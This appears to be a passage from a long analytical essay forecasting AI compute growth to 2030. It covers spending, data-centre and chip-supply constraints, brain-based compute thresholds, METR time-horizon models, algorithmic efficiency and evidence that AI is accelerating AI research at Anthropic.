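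If spending actually froze, annual purchases would start out much larger relative to the existing stock of compute. If the amount of compute sold grew 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers added about 33 million H100-equivalents that year and had about 53 million by the end of it. The same spending in 2027 would add another 50 million, nearly doubling the stock. A halt in spending growth would therefore take several years to have its full effect on the amount of compute available.

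Developers that rent chips may not get the full benefit of better hardware. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a July 2026 post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, short-term rental prices had risen by at least 40 per cent since February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the short-term price. Computation was getting cheaper to produce, but demand was rising so quickly that the chips' owners could charge more for it.

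### How long it takes to build

Edelman and Ho argue that growth will slow because larger investments take longer. They expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before funding the next. Each step also adds about a year to the wait, because the developer has to rely on slower parts of the supply chain.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
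|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI used more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho estimated that this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected this to slip to about 2035, because delays add up when each round of investment has to wait for results from the last.

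Investors have since waited less than Edelman and Ho assumed. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic signed contracts that run to 2045 without waiting to see how its current data centres perform. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that better evidence of returns, or faster construction, could weaken the effect. xAI, for example, had built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

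Construction times are better established. Epoch AI puts the typical time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6. These times exclude much of the planning. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun until the site's power capacity first reaches 1 gigawatt.

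Companies can build many sites at once, so a two-year build time does not by itself cap growth. Quartz (2026) reported that five gigawatt-scale sites were due to come online in 2026. But the build time does delay the response to unexpected demand. A company that decided in December 2026 that it needed another gigawatt would normally have to wait until early 2029 or take capacity from someone else.

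The size of the largest single site matters most for pre-training, which is hard to split between locations. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest site now is Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, but the trend would require about 6 million by then. Growth will slow unless another company builds a larger site than Hyperion.

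Power is a less certain limit. Edelman and Ho note that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Dylan Patel argued in March 2026 that the United States could expand its power supply fast enough. By August he was more worried about state politicians and cited attempts to restrict data centres in New York and Texas.

### Chip supply

AI companies have bought more chips partly by taking factory capacity from other products. Dwarkesh Patel divides the roughly threefold yearly growth in compute into three factors that multiply together: better chips (1.4x), new factories (1.2x) and the growing share of advanced chip production that goes to AI instead of phones and other devices (1.8x).

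AI's share of production cannot keep growing at that rate. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to use 86 per cent of the capacity for N3, a leading manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, by the end of 2027, up from 60 per cent. Taking the remaining 14 per cent would increase AI production by only a sixth. Without a rising share, growth falls to 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold a year. Dean reached almost the same result in 2025. He expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Multiplying that by his 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency also gives about 1.7.

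Demand for N3 rose suddenly because several large buyers switched to it at once. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Google's and Amazon's latest AI chips and parts of Nvidia's next systems among the products moving to N3, and says TSMC was unprepared.

More factories would solve the shortage, but they need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Kandek (2026), summarising Dylan Patel's March interview, writes that ASML ships about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030, which is growth of roughly 10 per cent a year. This growth might allow up to 200 gigawatts of new AI compute a year by then.

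Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel disagreed in August about whether money could speed up the expansion of chip production. Dwarkesh estimated that $6 billion of factory investment adds enough capacity to make chips for another gigawatt every year. Each gigawatt can earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so he thought the industry would surely pay suppliers to expand. Dylan agreed that it eventually would. But ASML depends on mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which only recently accepted that it would need to supply enough for 100 machines a year, and Dylan did not expect a much larger expansion in the next few years.

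The suppliers' caution is reasonable, since they would be left with idle factories if demand fell. TSMC planned to raise its capital expenditure by about a third, from $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. The hyperscalers roughly doubled theirs. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

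### Projections to 2030

The amount of new AI compute sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The table below starts from the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and shows three ways the world's stock could grow. In the first, yearly spending stays at $1 trillion. In the second, chip supply limits sales growth to 1.7-fold a year after 2027. In the third, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. All three assume that price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year and that no chips retire.

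| World stock at year end (millions) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 100 | 180 | 290 | 450 | $1 trillion |
| Limited chip supply after 2027 | 140 | 280 | 510 | 910 | $2.4 trillion |
| Recent growth continues | 140 | 350 | 870 | 2,200 | $8 trillion |

For recent growth to continue to 2030, the industry would have to spend about a quarter of today's American GDP in that year. If chip supply is the limit, spending would grow by only about 13 per cent a year after 2027, so chip production could limit compute before investors ran out of money. Memory and chip prices would probably rise in that case, pushing actual spending above this estimate.

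Dean forecast in 2025 that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This now looks slightly low, since the stock would reach that level even if spending did not grow in 2027. He also expected spending on AI data centres to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but it will probably do so about a year earlier. His forecast for individual training runs was too high. He expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by May 2025, but Grok 4, released two months later, used half that much compute. Developers had as many chips as Dean expected, but used fewer of them than he expected for their largest known runs.

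Dylan Patel projects that 30 gigawatts of capacity will be added in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Annual additions would grow by 67 per cent in 2027 but by only 30 to 40 per cent in 2029. The compute added each year would grow faster than that, because newer chips do much more computation per watt. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2029 would still cost about $4 trillion.

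Nesov (2025) makes the most pessimistic projection in *Slowdown After 2028*, based on the cost of the system that trains a single frontier model. The computing speed of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and their cost more than doubled each year. On that trend, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If funding stopped growing at $140 billion, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

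One reader replied that more factories and better chips would give growth of 1.56-fold a year, shortening the wait from 22 years to 17. The reader also argued that chipmakers' profit margins would collapse if investment growth slowed, making compute cheaper. Nesov answered that removing those margins entirely would save less than three years, because it could happen only once. The date of the slowdown is a weaker part of Nesov's argument, because yearly capital expenditure on AI is already near $1 trillion and $140 billion no longer looks like the most that investors would put into one system. But if they went on to fund the $770 billion system, the slowdown would come only two years later.

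Nesov expects the 2028 system to train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to what fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would give. If growth then fell to 1.4-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. If it fell to 1.7-fold, the limit set by chip supply, the run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁹. Two more years of fivefold growth would give 1.3 × 10³⁰, about nine times as much as 1.7-fold growth.

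## What the compute trend implies for AI progress

Limits on money and chips could cut growth in the compute used in the largest training runs from fivefold to less than twofold a year. How much that would slow AI progress depends on how much progress comes from compute and whether better algorithms could make up for having less compute. Since 2018, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data about the role of compute.

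### Two readings of the same data

OpenAI presented its 2018 analysis as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time. It thought compute was a main driver of progress, and its data showed compute was growing much faster than most people realised. If compute kept growing this fast and kept driving progress, very capable systems would arrive sooner than expected. Greg Brockman used the data to argue that AGI could plausibly be near.

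Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) started from the same premise about compute but came to the opposite conclusion. People already knew roughly what AI systems could do, and OpenAI's analysis showed them how much compute it had taken. If compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. The growth would also end sooner, since Carey had shown that nobody could pay for it for long. Progress should therefore slow fairly soon, and AI would be less advanced by then than people had hoped.

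By 2018, the compute used to train the best AI systems had risen 300,000-fold since AlexNet, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. Moore's law would have given a 12-fold increase, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Someone who had assumed that compute followed Moore's law would have to conclude that each tenfold increase had produced only a fifth as much progress as they had believed.

Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation, because people usually see rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while progress in developing new drugs has only held steady.

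*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay, replied that capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought and capability is what they thought, the algorithms must be worse than they thought. But nobody could measure capability precisely, so AI systems might instead have been more capable than they seemed. The essay conceded that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality was probably the better default.

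A reader's comment on the essay helps explain the disagreement. Someone who extrapolates from visible progress should expect human-level AI later after learning how much compute that progress used, while someone who forecasts from the compute such a system would need should expect it sooner.

Garfinkel had anticipated this second kind of forecast in a footnote. It requires an estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain, based on evidence other than recent AI progress. It also assumes that developers will reach that amount before compute growth ends, and that this much compute is nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what people do. OpenAI's data would then bring the expected date of AGI forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel thought it very hard to make a convincing case for all three steps. Even if someone did, the data would mainly change the timing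 expected by people who already thought AGI was coming soon, and would give little reason to think near-term AGI more likely.

### Brain-based thresholds

Carey proposed several such thresholds in 2018. One is the compute needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood. An AI system with that much compute should learn to solve about the same range of problems as an 18-year-old if it learns as efficiently as a person, has similar built-in knowledge and gets similar data. The median published estimate for simulating a brain was 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so the total is 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days.

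AI systems may need more practice than people do. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game. Carey therefore set a second threshold at 300 years of brain simulation. A third threshold is simulating the evolution of nervous systems, with 10²⁵ neurons running for a billion years.

*On AI and Compute* argued that Carey's estimates were too high because they measured the compute needed to simulate a physical brain rather than the useful computation the brain performs. It preferred figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which come from comparing parts of the brain with software that does a similar job, such as machine vision.

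| Threshold | Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) | Known model near or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years, Carey's lowest estimate | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10²² | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 18 years, essay's upper estimate | 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 300 years, essay's upper estimate | 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 2025 |
| 18 years, Carey's median | 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 2025 |
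| 300 years, Carey's median | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | None |
| 18 years, Carey's highest estimate | 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10³³ | None |
| Evolution, Carey's lowest estimate | Not applicable | 3 × 10⁴¹ | None |

Carey expected the largest run to reach the median childhood threshold within three and a half years if compute kept growing at its 2018 rate. It took seven years, and Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is so close to the threshold that it could be on either side.

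The median is less precise than it looks. Carey explained it as 10¹¹ neurons multiplied by 1.2 million operations per neuron per second, but that gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, not 10¹⁸. With the lower figure, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Grok 4 clearly passed. The estimates for an 18-year childhood span 11.5 orders of magnitude, and training compute growing fivefold a year would take more than 16 years to cross that range. The range is so wide that almost any arrival date for human-level AI would have matched one of the estimates.

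The lowest estimate failed its test, because AlphaGo Zero used about nine times that much compute and learned only to play Go. By the essay's figures, AlphaZero used about as much compute as a blackbird's brain would in 18 years. A reader objected that a blackbird can cope with the open world and has to learn without millions of practice rounds. The essay's author replied that training is more like evolution than like one bird's life, which would make a childhood the wrong comparison.

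The median estimate was more accurate. By early 2026, when Grok 4 was the largest known model, leading systems had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to Bengio and colleagues. They still made mistakes that few adults would, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, and often failed to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Even so, models trained with roughly this much compute can do a large share of the intellectual work of educated adults. Developers achieved this without simulating a brain's chemistry or rerunning evolution, which is good evidence against the highest thresholds.

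This is much weaker evidence that 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a special amount. Models' abilities improved well before any known model reached that amount, and GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5, probably with less compute. The models also don't meet Carey's condition of similar data. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, roughly a thousandth of the text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Today's models seem to make up for learning less efficiently than people by using far more data.

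Garfinkel correctly predicted that compute would not keep growing at its 2018 rate, but wrongly expected AI to be underwhelming once growth slowed. Compute rose by 5.5 orders of magnitude from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and by only 3.5 from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Yet useful abilities improved much more in the second period, as AI went from playing board games to writing software. Past returns on compute were therefore a poor guide to later ones. Garfinkel had allowed for major changes to the status quo, and the switch from game-playing systems to language models was arguably one.

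Carey also suggested asking whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. In terms of compute alone, AlphaGo Zero was a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet, and another increase of that size would bring it to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest training run would reach that level in spring 2028 if compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4 onward.

### How much a slowdown would delay progress

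METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly.

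They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assumed that developers improve their algorithms by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ ÷ β times that rate. A slowdown in compute therefore does damage twice, because developers have less for the final training run and less for the experiments that improve their methods. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total,

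growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of total R&D compute

Here γ is the effect of training compute on the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Growth is measured in logarithms, so if compute doubles half as often, the horizon does too, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

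To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They did not consider this decisive, because they had only two families and inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

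The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they would reach it seven years late. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

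Distant milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose progress continues at full speed for two years and then at half speed. A milestone that was three years away would take four years, and one that was six years away would take ten.

The dates already look too late. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The growth rate of training compute did not double at the same time. The acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which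 developers reward a model for good results. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

This is a problem for a model in which progress is proportional to growth in compute. It does not show that compute has stopped mattering, because a new training method can speed up progress for a few years while compute contributes as much as before. But a forecast based on compute alone can be badly wrong when methods change.

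### Better algorithms and diminishing returns

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that it improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Gundlach and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 2.8-fold for language models. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, cites a slower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

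These gains help offset the diminishing returns to compute. Gundlach and colleagues used a scaling law in which loss equals 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155, where C is training compute. By this formula, the 25-fold increase in compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would lower loss from 1.83 to 1.78, a drop of less than 3 per cent.

One analysis concluded that cheaper models would eventually catch up. It compares a developer whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The first developer's advantage in loss, a measure of prediction error, grows for a little over three years, then shrinks because extra spending reduces an error that is already small. If its spending stopped growing after five years, the gap would hardly change. On this view, a slowdown in spending would have little effect on model performance.

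However, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a model can do. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues found that a larger developer's lead lasts longer on tasks with several steps. They were unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that are not in human text, or to contests where a slight advantage decides the winner. The evidence on long software tasks makes their conclusion less convincing for the work developers now care about most.

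Lu describes diminishing returns as a rise in the resources needed for each further improvement. If loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^−κ, halving it takes 2^(1 ÷ κ) times as much compute. That is about 90 times as much with the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues used, but about 60,000 times with Lu's example of 0.063. The power and time required depend on this compute divided by the efficiency with which developers supply it.

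Lu also calculates how far the loss would fall if a developer used the same physical resources every year. With κ at 0.063, ten years of training without any improvement in efficiency would reduce the loss above the floor by about 14 per cent. The reduction would be 25 per cent if efficiency doubled every two years, and 31 per cent if it doubled every 16 months. Lu concludes that scaling cannot continue without repeated doublings in efficiency. This is right for a fixed budget, but developers have so far relied more on raising budgets than on efficiency. The need for efficiency gains also does not guarantee that they will continue.

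### Why better algorithms may need more compute

If algorithms improved independently of compute, AI progress would slow considerably less when compute growth slowed. Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and progress that had taken one year would take 1.8 years. If algorithmic progress instead slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute would only double each year, and the same progress would take four years.

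Algorithmic progress probably depends at least partly on compute. Most new ideas fail, and researchers usually find out which ones work by training models with them. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the most promising ideas need tests on large models, which take a lot of compute. In 2024, OpenAI used far more of its R&D compute for work such as experiments than for final training runs.

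More or better researchers could reduce this dependence by choosing experiments more carefully and wasting fewer runs. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their model, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. AI systems that do research could increase labour much faster. The study leaves out this possibility, known as a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an increasing rate without more compute.

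### What sped up progress in 2026

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI helping with research.

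The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence about what caused it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

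Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

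If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capability comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally put the effect at about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

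METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments may have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In his example, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress roughly doubles, or quadruples if the company also gives them four times the compute. When both inputs rise in proportion, AI's boost to labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect, which would lower METR's 80 per cent to 44 per cent.

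This correction could be too large. Anthropic's extra compute was expensive and was also needed to serve customers, so R&D compute may not have grown as fast as researchers' output. But Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so experiments probably received much more compute. Even if AI made the extra experiments worth running, the acceleration would have been smaller without the chips to run them.

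*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises another of METR's findings, that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But METR was looking only about a year ahead, at a company whose compute was growing rapidly, so its finding is only weak evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

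A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. People were still involved in the company's research.

Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google, and the two companies used different measures. Google also assessed itself, whereas outside researchers examined Anthropic. If AI can automate parts of a laboratory's research without speeding up its progress, something else probably limited that progress, perhaps ideas or compute for experiments.

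The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes staff gives a rough estimate of the AI labour needed to offset a slowdown in compute growth. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would double half as often. To keep the time horizon growing at its old rate, the effective supply of research labour would then have to grow about 8.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. The tenfold boost from AI that Cotra estimates would cover the difference for less than a year and a half. After that, AI would have to keep making researchers about five times as productive each year as the year before. The calculation assumes that labour can keep replacing compute. If testing ideas requires a minimum amount of compute, no increase in labour would be enough.
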